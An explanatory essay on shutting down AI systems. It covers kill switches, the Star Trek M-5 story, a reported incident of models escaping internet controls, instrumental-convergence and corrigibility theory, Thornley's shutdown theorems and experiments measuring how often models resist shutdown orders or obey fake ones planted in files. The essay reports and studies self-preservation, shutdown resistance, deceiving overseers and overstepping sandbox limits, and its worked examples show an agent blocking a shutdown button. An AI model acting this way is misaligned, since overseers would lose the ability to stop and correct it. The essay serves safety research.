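# AI shutdown that does not depend on the system's cooperation or on the infrastructure it runs

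## What it takes to switch off an AI system

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system means halting its operation, whether for maintenance or because it is doing harm. Most software is easy to shut down because someone can close the program or cut the power. An agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or equipment to complete a task, is harder to stop because it may be able to act on the same machinery that people would use to stop it. Shutdown also becomes harder once a hospital, a bank or a utility cannot operate without the system. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. This was a real failure of control, but those were research models running with reduced safeguards,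 as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out, so the incident is weak evidence about the average chatbot.

Politicians and journalists usually discuss the remedy as a "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, use the term for anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants already have such systems. For AI, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, calls the switch more of an aspiration than a reality in an interview with Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

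### The M-5 computer

The 1968 *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" illustrates most of the difficulties of switching off an AI system. The starship Enterprise takes aboard M-5, an experimental computer that Richard Daystrom designed to run the whole ship, and only twenty crew members stay on. Captain Kirk has the chief engineer, Scott, connect M-5 to the ship's main power. M-5 does well in a mock battle, but then it changes course and destroys an automated ore freighter. The crew spends much of the rest of the episode trying to turn it off.

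Kirk first tries the cut-off switch on his chair on the bridge. The switch was fitted for the test and should return the ship to manual control, according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, but it does nothing. The helmsman cannot steer, and Scott cannot engage the manual override from his own station, as Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* recounts. The plot doesn't explain the wiring, but the switch most likely shared a control path with M-5. If so, the order to hand back the ship had to pass through controls that M-5 was already running, and M-5 could refuse it.

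Kirk then goes down to engineering to turn M-5 off, and a force field knocks him back. The off control is on M-5 itself, in a room M-5 can defend, and the force field presumably runs on the power that Scott connected.

The crew next tries to unplug M-5. When Ensign Harper moves to disconnect it from the engines, a beam from the computer kills him and connects M-5 directly to the warp engine, the ship's main drive. After that, nobody can cut power to the computer without also cutting power to the ship. This time, the crew's plan depended on the same power supply as M-5.

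Scott and the science officer, Spock, then crawl into a service tube to bypass M-5's hold on the helm and navigation. They believe they have succeeded, but according to *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Myers and Atkinson, 2010), M-5 moved its controls to other circuits as soon as they began and left the old relays looking active to waste their time. The override used M-5's own wiring, so M-5 could detect the work and route around it.

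Kirk finally stops M-5 with an argument. By then it has mistaken a war game for a real attack and killed everyone aboard another starship, the Excalibur. Daystrom tries to reason with it and breaks down. Kirk then has it scan the wreck for survivors and persuades it that it has committed murder, and M-5 shuts itself down in atonement. Spock and Scott finish disconnecting it only afterwards, as the official synopsis on the fan site TrekCore confirms. The successful stop therefore depended on M-5's cooperation just as much as the switch on the chair did, because Kirk had no other option left and his argument worked only because M-5 cared about murder.

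The episode is useful only to illustrate who depends on what. It proves nothing about real systems, because its writers decided what every cable did. Real AI systems have no force fields, and nobody has scripted them to discover a conscience. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, a study hosted by the University of Southern California, notes that M-5 turns violent because the plot gives it its inventor's unstable emotional profile. The study also connects the story to the fear of losing one's job to a machine.

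### Two ways of depending on the system

The Enterprise's crew relied on M-5 to obey, because every method they tried for stopping it depended on something it controlled. The ship also relied on M-5 to function, so when the computer went dead, the Enterprise was adrift with its shields down in front of a fleet that had permission to destroy it.

If a shutdown relies on the system obeying an instruction to stop, a program that has frozen or misreads the instruction blocks it as completely as one that deliberately resists. Formal accounts explain why a capable system might resist, but the engineering concern does not depend on them. A cooperation-independent shutdown is one that succeeds regardless of the system's computations, goals or outputs.

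Reliance on the service is a matter of separability, which is how far a service can continue safely after someone disconnects the AI. High separability usually requires a fallback, meaning people, simpler software or a weaker model that can take over when the AI stops. Where nothing can take over, there should at least be a safe state, a condition in which the equipment or service can be left stopped without causing further harm. For example, a lift is in a safe state when it is standing at a floor with its doors open, but not when it is stuck between floors with a patient on a trolley inside.

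A company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers (the example extends one in Gulf News) may be unable to reliably stop the agent or unable to do without it, and it can have either problem alone. If a clerk could take over all the payments tomorrow, but the only stop button sends the agent a message asking it to wind up its work, the company can do without the agent but cannot be sure of stopping it. If instead the bank will block the agent's login as soon as the finance director rings, whatever the agent does, but the clerk left two years ago and nobody else knows what each supplier is owed, the company can stop the agent within minutes, but unpaid suppliers may stop delivering by the end of the week.

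Solving one of these problems can leave the other unsolved, and even a perfect cut-off does little good if nobody is willing to use it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even when it is easy to build, because shutting down carries competitive and operational costs.

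*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion at the British foreign ministry, also separates a system's motives for resisting shutdown from the properties that make it hard to unplug. It lists six such properties: rapid gains in power, gains or aims that people fail to perceive, robustness through having many points of failure, dependence, active defence, and expansion by copying or growth. Any one of them may be enough. M-5 had several, including a second power source, a force field and a ship that could not manage without it. The essay predicts that the earliest trouble with AI will come from dependence, perhaps as much from people's emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic need. It offers no measurements to support this, but it does identify a problem that a purely technical account misses. Everyone who would lose by the shutdown has a reason to oppose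 it, so people may not agree to unplug the system.

### What there is to switch off

The parts of an AI system are often in different places and have different owners. The trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, which anyone with access to the file can copy. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and for large models it happens on specialised chips in data centres. Ordinary code around the model gives it tasks and passes on its answers. In an agent, this code also carries out the actions, such as turning generated text into an email or a bank transfer.

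A stop can act on one part of an AI system and leave the others running. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, acts on inference. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), every research job gets an identifier, which the software running the model checks with a central service before it answers a request. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the service marks the job as stopped and denies its next request. The job's own code keeps running and may send more requests, but it gets no more output from the model. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds rather than immediately because OpenAI caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

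Control Room also halts model output if Control Room itself breaks down. This design is fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power, signal or permission puts the system in its safe state. Whether halting output is safe depends on the AI's job. It is safe in a research experiment, but if an AI sets the dose on a hospital pump, halting its output is safe only if the pump can operate sensibly without it.

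People use "shutting down" for at least four different actions. Pausing halts a system's activity and keeps everything needed to resume it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused research workloads that allowed its most advanced models to execute code or reach the internet, TechSpot reported. OpenAI later let some of them resume under tighter controls, but many that involved its Astra model had to wait until they met new requirements, such as network isolation and reduced privileges. Restricting lets a system keep running within tighter limits, as happened with the workloads that resumed. A restriction can be as small as a block on a single network address.

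Disconnecting cuts the system off from something it needs or acts on, such as electricity, the network or the link between an agent's code and its model. Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends being ready to cut that last link, because ending the agent's processes may not be enough. A disconnection can remove power from one chip or from an entire data centre, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the broader the action, the more collateral damage it may cause.

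Deleting means erasing the weights, and it is often the least useful of the four actions in an emergency. It works only if it reaches every copy. It also destroys material that investigators might want, and it cannot reverse a payment that has already gone out. The other three actions must also reach every copy to work. Vermeer told Hall that a cut-off is probably trivial when a company knows which servers a model is running on, and may amount to unplugging a cable, but that it is almost impossible on a global scale.

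*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) treats emergency shutdown as one of a range of corrections a developer can make to a model after release. Having a range matters because an operator who has only the most drastic option will hesitate to use it.

### The five steps of a stop

Any stop has five steps. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide to act, cut the system off, bring whatever it was running to a safe state, and confirm that all this has worked. O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The five steps fall mostly within the second and third phases. They divide execution further because each part of it can fail separately.

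People can have data that shows a problem and still fail to notice it because they misinterpret the data. Well before the attack on the freighter, Scott found that M-5 was shutting down power on some decks while drawing more for itself. Daystrom explained that the decks were empty, and the test went on. Rapid or hidden gains in power, the first two properties in *Can't we just unplug it?*, make problems harder to notice because they leave little time or little to see.

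The person in charge then has to match the incident to a remedy. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, that person needs to know where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them. Nitzberg worries, in Hall, that people may have to decide before they have all the information. One answer is to settle in advance what to do in case of doubt. When monitoring flags a suspicious activity, OpenAI expects the responsible team to pause it unless the team can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The activity can still run for up to half an hour under this rule.

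By comparison, the cut-off itself can be quick. OpenAI's August monitoring plan, as TechSpot reported it, aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If the alert and the review each took the full time allowed, an hour would pass before Control Room's 35 seconds began. This sum is only an illustration, because the figures come from different announcements and are targets or upper limits. It suggests, though, that a faster switch would save little time unless detection and judgement also sped up. Robustness, defence or copying can defeat the cut-off outright, for example through a second power source, a guarded room or another instance on someone else's servers.

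Switching off an AI system also involves reaching a safe state, a step that is easy to overlook. If the payment agent has already sent an instruction to the bank, stopping the agent may not cancel it, and someone has to find out whether the money is pending, gone or still recoverable. Halting changes to customer records does not undo the changes already made. The Enterprise had no safe state to reach. Once M-5 was off, Kirk had no working communications to call the other ships, so he ordered the shields kept down and hoped the opposing commander would not fire on a visibly defenceless ship. The commander held his fire, but no shutdown design should rely on that.

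Confirming that a system has stopped requires evidence from outside that system. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest a problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. Spock and Scott made a similar mistake when they trusted the relays in front of them. The crew learned the truth when Sulu and Chekov tried the helm controls and the ship did not respond. The equivalent test for the payment agent is to ask the bank what has left the account since the stop.

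## Why a capable system might resist shutdown

A system can fail to stop without having any motive to resist. But researchers have argued since at least 2008 that an agent that competently pursues almost any goal will often have a reason to keep itself running. If they are right, a system could resist shutdown even if its task is harmless and nobody designed it to resist.

### Instrumental convergence

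Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out an early version of the argument. He argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design, he says, will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Self-protection is one of them. His opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes at length in *The Veto Variable*, is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, even though nobody programmed it to, because it can't win games while it is off.

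In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the usual form of the general claim, the thesis of instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something worth pursuing for the sake of something else, as people earn money in order to spend it. Bostrom's thesis, as Clark quotes it, is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes acquiring resources, keeping one's goals unchanged and staying in existence. An agent need not value its own survival for this to apply, because survival is useful for whatever it does value.

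In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose objective is to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch helps it achieve that objective. Russell expects the same of a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, and of "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer stresses the words "more or less" because a designer could give a machine the objective of shutting down, and one proposed solution is based on doing so.

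A system has a reason to stay on when continuing would serve its goal better than stopping. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this condition as V(continue | h) > V(stop | h), where h is everything that has happened so far and V is the value of a plan under the system's goal, counting its disadvantages as well as its benefits. The condition may not hold if the system has already finished its task, if another machine can take over, or if the goal itself gives weight to authorised interruption. Even when it does hold, the system will resist only if it acts on the comparison and can do something that might affect the interruption.

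Researchers dispute how strong the tendency is. Clark reports a 2025 objection by J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found some bias towards keeping their desires intact and their options open, but concluded that nobody should think such an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Clark answers in a single-author preprint that the argument does not depend on desires being randomly selected. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping before that time is up makes success less likely by definition. This shows that the agent has an incentive to avoid being stopped but not how strong the incentive is, and Clark concedes that it therefore does not predict what the agent will do. An agent with little left to gain might lose more than it gains by interfering with a shutdown.

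### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what a system without this incentive would look like. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these four:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
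3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

The last two conditions require much more than obeying an order. A payment agent that noticed a broken stop button and told nobody would fail the third condition without disobeying anyone. It would fail the fourth if it started a second program with no stop button to handle overnight invoices.

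Soares and colleagues then tried to define a goal that would make an agent behave properly with a single shutdown button. Their simplest attempt scores the agent on its normal work until somebody presses the button, and then rewards it for shutting down. They proved that if the shutdown reward is too low compared with what the agent can score by working, the agent can gain by keeping the programmers from pressing the button, for instance by deceiving them. They also proved that if the reward is too high, the agent can gain by getting them to press it, and it might do deliberate harm to provoke them.

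In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) narrows the question to one that decision theory can analyze precisely: how to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. The third condition matters because developers may not accept an agent that shuts down when told to but does little else.

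For some systems, shutdown depends only on what people want. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is one example, because it does not know that people can shut it down and could not prevent it. If an agent can disable its own off switch, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants. "Wants" is shorthand here, and Thornley allows that an agent may only act as if it had wants.

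### Thornley's model

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent making a single choice. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The agent believes a press has probability g if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher probability h if it tries to cause one. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise, it carries on. The agent's choice changes only how likely each outcome is, so in this first version it loses nothing by interfering.

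Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options are available. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. It thinks at least one step ahead, judging an action by what it predicts will follow. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers. It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes it ranks equally. Finally, it ranks two futures equally if they differ only in whether it tampered with the shutdown button.

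Thornley proves from these assumptions that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and that an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get it pressed.

Suppose a payment agent's goal assigns 10 points to carrying on, which lets it finish the month's payments, and 2 points to stopping now. The agent believes the finance director is 50 per cent likely to press the shutdown button if the agent does nothing. It could lower that to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points on average, while preventing the press is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If stopping were worth 12 points instead of 2, causing the press would have the highest average value.

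| Action | Chance of a press | Average value if stopping is worth 2 | Average value if stopping is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Prevent the press | 10% | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Cause the press | 90% | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The theorem depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes, not on their scores or the size of the gap between them. An agent that scored stopping at 9.9 would still prevent the press, because interfering loses it no points. With scores like these, only an exact tie leaves the agent with no reason to interfere with the button.

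Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to design an agent that ranks stopping early and stopping late equally. The theorem adds the assumption that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Consider an agent whose job is to discover facts, and short and long runs in which it finds between zero and five of them. To be of much use, it must generally prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with three, it must then prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. So of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most six can be ties. In the other thirty, the agent has a preference about when it stops, which gives it a reason to interfere.

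Interfering with the shutdown button usually takes time that an agent could spend on its task. Thornley's third theorem addresses this tradeoff. Suppose an agent is patient enough to pass up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. If early shutdown matters to it only because of the facts it would lose, it will also pass up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more to prevent shutdown. A designer could remove that patience, but this would also make the agent less useful.

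### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the conclusion, which others draw from results such as Thornley's, that it is difficult to design a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Without this conclusion, people who worry about extinction have no answer to the suggestion that someone could simply switch the system off. Thorstad argues that they have not supplied the premises this conclusion requires. He does not challenge Thornley's mathematics.

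He begins by pointing out that an agent may have more than one goal. Staying on may help it fetch coffee, but it may also have the goal of respecting what people want, and resisting them conflicts with that. Showing that self-preservation serves one goal therefore does not show that it serves the agent's goals taken together. A defender of the argument would have to say what other goals the agent has and how it weighs them all against one another.

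Expecting an agent to resist shutdown in catastrophic situations requires a further assumption, because many goals would fare very badly if humanity died out. One must assume either that the agent doesn't value people's welfare and preferences for their own sake, or that its other goals can often outweigh a catastrophe. Thorstad considers these strong premises, and they don't follow from the observation that staying on is generally useful.

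Thorstad's objection to Thornley's theorem rests on conditional preferences. His dog prefers eating what it finds on a walk to leaving it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Thornley's agent ranks running above stopping before anyone has asked it for anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes two things. First, it is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent should revise its estimate of what running is worth. Second, the request becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer rank tampering and not tampering equally, because tampering now means defying someone, so Thornley's assumption of indifference to interference fails. Kirk's last argument with M-5 illustrates the first effect, because he gave the computer evidence about its own conduct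 and it then ranked stopping above running.

Whether the payment agent resists shutdown depends on its values. Suppose an urgent request convinces it that carrying on brings a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If its goal scores a disaster at −1,000, carrying on is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 points, compared with 2 points for stopping, so the agent has reason to help the director reach the button. If its goal ignores harm to people and scores a disaster at zero, carrying on is still worth 9.5 points, and the agent still prevents the director from pressing the button. Thornley's theorem applies to both agents, provided they are indifferent to interference as such, but it can't be used to predict which of them training is likely to produce.

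In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled what an agent learns from training. In their model, as Thorstad describes it, the agent learns a scoring rule that fits everything it met in training, and all such rules are equally likely. They construct a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, in which most of those rules favour continuing. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the rules are equally likely. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and he cites research in which current models also generalise to new cases, though imperfectly. If so, an agent that had learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings would probably honour them in an unfamiliar one.

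Papers that predate Thorstad's contain possible answers to him. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that is uncertain about its goal and learns more from its environment, and so might treat a request as evidence, but they were not reassured. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them. Learning what satisfies people cannot teach it that satisfaction was the wrong target. Clark makes a similar distinction, limiting his argument to agents that treat their objective as settled and see no corrective value in an override. He accepts that the incentive to resist can reverse for an agent with real uncertainty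 about its objective.

Thornley grants that an agent which always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted it to, but he argues that such an agent is hard to train, because human preferences are complex and developers understand little of what goes on inside the systems they train. He also thinks that training an agent specifically against interfering with its shutdown button would not be enough. Developers can penalise the kinds of interference they have thought of, but they cannot tell whether the agent has acquired a general aversion to interference or several narrow ones. They also cannot measure how strong the aversion is, so a large enough opportunity might outweigh it. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes disobey without being dangerous, as his dog does, and that nobody would need to instil the aversion unless the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe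 and ignore requests to stop.

Thorstad has a good case on extinction, because neither theorem supplies the premises about values that the conclusion needs. But most decisions to stop an AI system have lower stakes. A hospital or a bank needs its agent to stop when the harm is a wrong dose or an hour of duplicate payments, and the agent might not recognise either as a disaster. Thorstad does not expect critics to contest that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will resist shutdown in some situations, and this is enough to give engineers a problem. His point about conditional preferences is also useful to them, since it suggests that a clear order with a reason will meet less resistance than a bare one.

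### Measurements on current models

In a 2026 paper that Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

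Thorstad does not find these rates surprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction said to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

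Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a follow-up to the experiment on three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when they told the models how to shut themselves down. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted most in that case, so the result suggests that the earlier resistance came largely from unclear instructions.

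Thorstad also cautions that the task involved no serious harm and that one study of one task is weak support for a broad conclusion. He attributes most of the problem to Grok 4 and reads most of the results from the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading fits the runs in which the models were instructed to comply. But in the runs without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and an operator in an emergency may not phrase every instruction well.

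*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. It inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents working on software tasks and observed how the model under test responded. The request came in six forms, including a plain order to stop, a production emergency and a warning that the budget was running out. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. The study ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50 tasks from each of three collections, the six forms of request and ten insertion points in each recording. A reply counted as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or went on working.

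Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of test tasks. It was 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

These figures depend heavily on the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the request arrived as plain text that the model could not verify. Separately, they planted fake shutdown orders in files the agent would read during its work. The correct response to these is to ignore them and keep working. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

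| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Without the check, the models that complied most readily with genuine orders also tended to obey fake ones most often. Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion of an order that anyone could have written. Suspicion cannot explain all of it, because on SWE-chat 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. In about a quarter of the non-compliant replies there, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, but that does not establish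 what caused the behaviour.

The six forms of request also partly test Thorstad's suggestion that reasons help. In all three collections, non-compliance was lowest when the model was told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. It was higher when the request cited a production emergency, at 6.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and models that did not comply usually questioned whether the emergency was genuine. So a reason can make an order less believable. None of the six forms included a warning that the model's own work was causing harm, which is closer to the case Thorstad has in mind.

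Biyani and colleagues measured whether models comply with an order, not whether they would try to keep people from giving one. A model that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, and a model that had acquired a different goal in training might resist more. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and the average estimate was 0.975 out of 1 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.788 for SWE-chat.

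### What a designer can assume

No model in the ShutdownMod tests complied in every scenario, so designers cannot assume that a model will obey. Even a low rate of non-compliance matters when there are many agents. If the 1.4 per cent rate from SWE-chat held in real use, an operator who told 1,000 agents to stop could expect about 14 to continue, and would have to identify them. The true rate in a given workplace could be well above or below that, since the tests covered only software tasks.

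In the same measurements, most of the models stopped nearly every time when they could verify the order, so the results don't support assuming that every model would resist shutdown as M-5 did. The theorems describe when an agent would have a reason to resist, but they don't show how many real systems are in that position.

It therefore makes sense to ask the agent to shut down first and keep a stronger measure in reserve. A request is easy to make, usually works, and may give the agent a chance to leave its work in order. The reserve measure should not pass through the model. When an order reaches a model as text, the model has to accept both that the order is genuine and that it outweighs the task, and these tests included failures of both kinds. If the bank blocks the payment agent's login, the block works whether or not the agent accepts these things, and a forged message in an invoice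 cannot trigger it.

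## Designs that make a system accept shutdown

An operator would seldom need a backup measure if the agent had no reason to refuse a request to stop. Researchers have tried to remove any reason to refuse by changing what an agent values, what it believes about people or how it learns. Five of these designs have formal results, but these hold only if the agent turns out as its designers intended.

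### Utility indifference

An agent has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button only if it scores running and stopping differently. Stuart Armstrong therefore proposed adding a correction to the score for stopping so that the two scores are always equal. Soares and colleagues analysed this idea in their paper on corrigibility.

The payment agent in the earlier example scored carrying on at 10 points and stopping at 2. A correction of 8 points brings stopping up to 10. Leaving the button alone, preventing a press and causing one are then all worth 10 points, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. The correction has to change with the value of carrying on. If new invoices raise that value to 15, a fixed correction of 8 would leave stopping at 10, and the agent would again have a reason to prevent a press.

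In general, let N be the agent's average score if nobody presses the button, S its average score for stopping if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. The correction is N − S, so the agent's overall average is

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

The agent chooses its actions as though nobody will ever press the shutdown button, so it doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

For the same reason, the agent places no value on having a button that works. If the code that listens for the button takes up memory, and deleting it would let the agent finish the payments a little sooner, raising N from 10 to 10.1, the agent deletes it. The agent also has no reason to report a broken button or to build a button into a second program it starts, so it can fail the third and fourth conditions for corrigibility. It won't prepare for being stopped either. A list of half-finished payments would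 help the clerk who takes over, but only if somebody presses the button, so the agent won't put any effort into keeping one.

The correction can create a new incentive to cause a press. Suppose the bank rejects half of all payment batches, and the agent scores 10 for an accepted batch and 0 for a rejected one, so that N is 5. The agent could alert the finance director only when the bank rejects a batch, knowing that she will press the button. Every batch without a press is then an accepted one, so N rises to 10 although no more suppliers get paid. A designer could avoid this by basing the correction on what would have happened in the same circumstances without a press, but the agent would then have to estimate that outcome correctly.

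The design is also hard to build. A language model's goals come from training, so a designer cannot edit a term in a formula to change them. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, an October 2026 report on experiments with a later design, describes many proposals in this field as either difficult to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. Even with a perfect correction, shutdown would still depend on the agent to carry it out and to keep the button working.

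### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the resulting game, in which the agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

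Let U be the value to the person of the action the agent proposes, and let doing nothing or being switched off be worth 0. An agent that decides alone acts only if E[U], the average of U over everything the agent considers possible, is positive, so deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0). A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring to that person is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of deciding alone, and it is more whenever the person might prevent a mistake.

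Suppose the payment agent has prepared a batch that it thinks is correct with probability 0.6, worth +10, and fraudulent with probability 0.4, worth −10. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a director who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the director blocks the batch if it is fraudulent. Unlike an indifferent agent, this agent has a reason to protect the off switch, which is worth 6 − 2 = 4 points to it.

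Now suppose the director decides wrongly with probability e, whether the batch is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e points. At e = 0.4 this equals the 2 points from paying at once, so the agent has no incentive to defer. If the director errs more often than that, the agent does better by ignoring her.

The agent becomes less tolerant of human error as it grows more confident. If it thinks the batch is correct with some probability p above one half, then by the same calculation it has a reason to defer only while e is smaller than 1 − p, meaning that the director is wrong less often than the agent expects to be wrong itself. An agent that is 99 per cent sure gains nothing by deferring to a director who errs twice in a hundred decisions. This holds whether the agent is sure because it is well informed or because it is badly mistaken about what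 people want.

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game with machine-learning models that learn from a person's choices. They proved that the agent always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the agent can stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person values. Standard neural networks that give a single best guess do not do this. The researchers also proved that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently each time. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind. In the payment example, the apparent irrationality could lead the agent to overestimate e and so defer less than it should.

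Sven Neth raised two further objections in a 2025 paper, "Off-switching not guaranteed". First, the agent might not value learning. Free information never lowers the expected score of an agent that maximises expected utility and trusts itself to update its beliefs correctly, but an agent that treats risk differently may prefer to decide without it. Second, an agent that values learning may be unsure that it will learn the person's actual preferences. For example, a payment agent that suspects somebody has deceived the director has less reason to wait for her decision.

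Conitzer points out that the design also requires the people in charge to be able to judge whether the AI should be shut down, and to act on that judgement even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying the AI's benefits.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of value from the task can outweigh it. Once the director has said "stop", the agent no longer compares its confidence with her error rate. But it has to learn that she wants it to stop if she says so and to continue if she doesn't, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is hard to learn from data about preferences. The priority also doesn't help if the agent fails to recognise the instruction or has learned a different ranking.

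### Safe interruptibility

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. If people often interrupt it during training, it may learn to avoid the situations where this happens. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined which learning methods do not have this problem.

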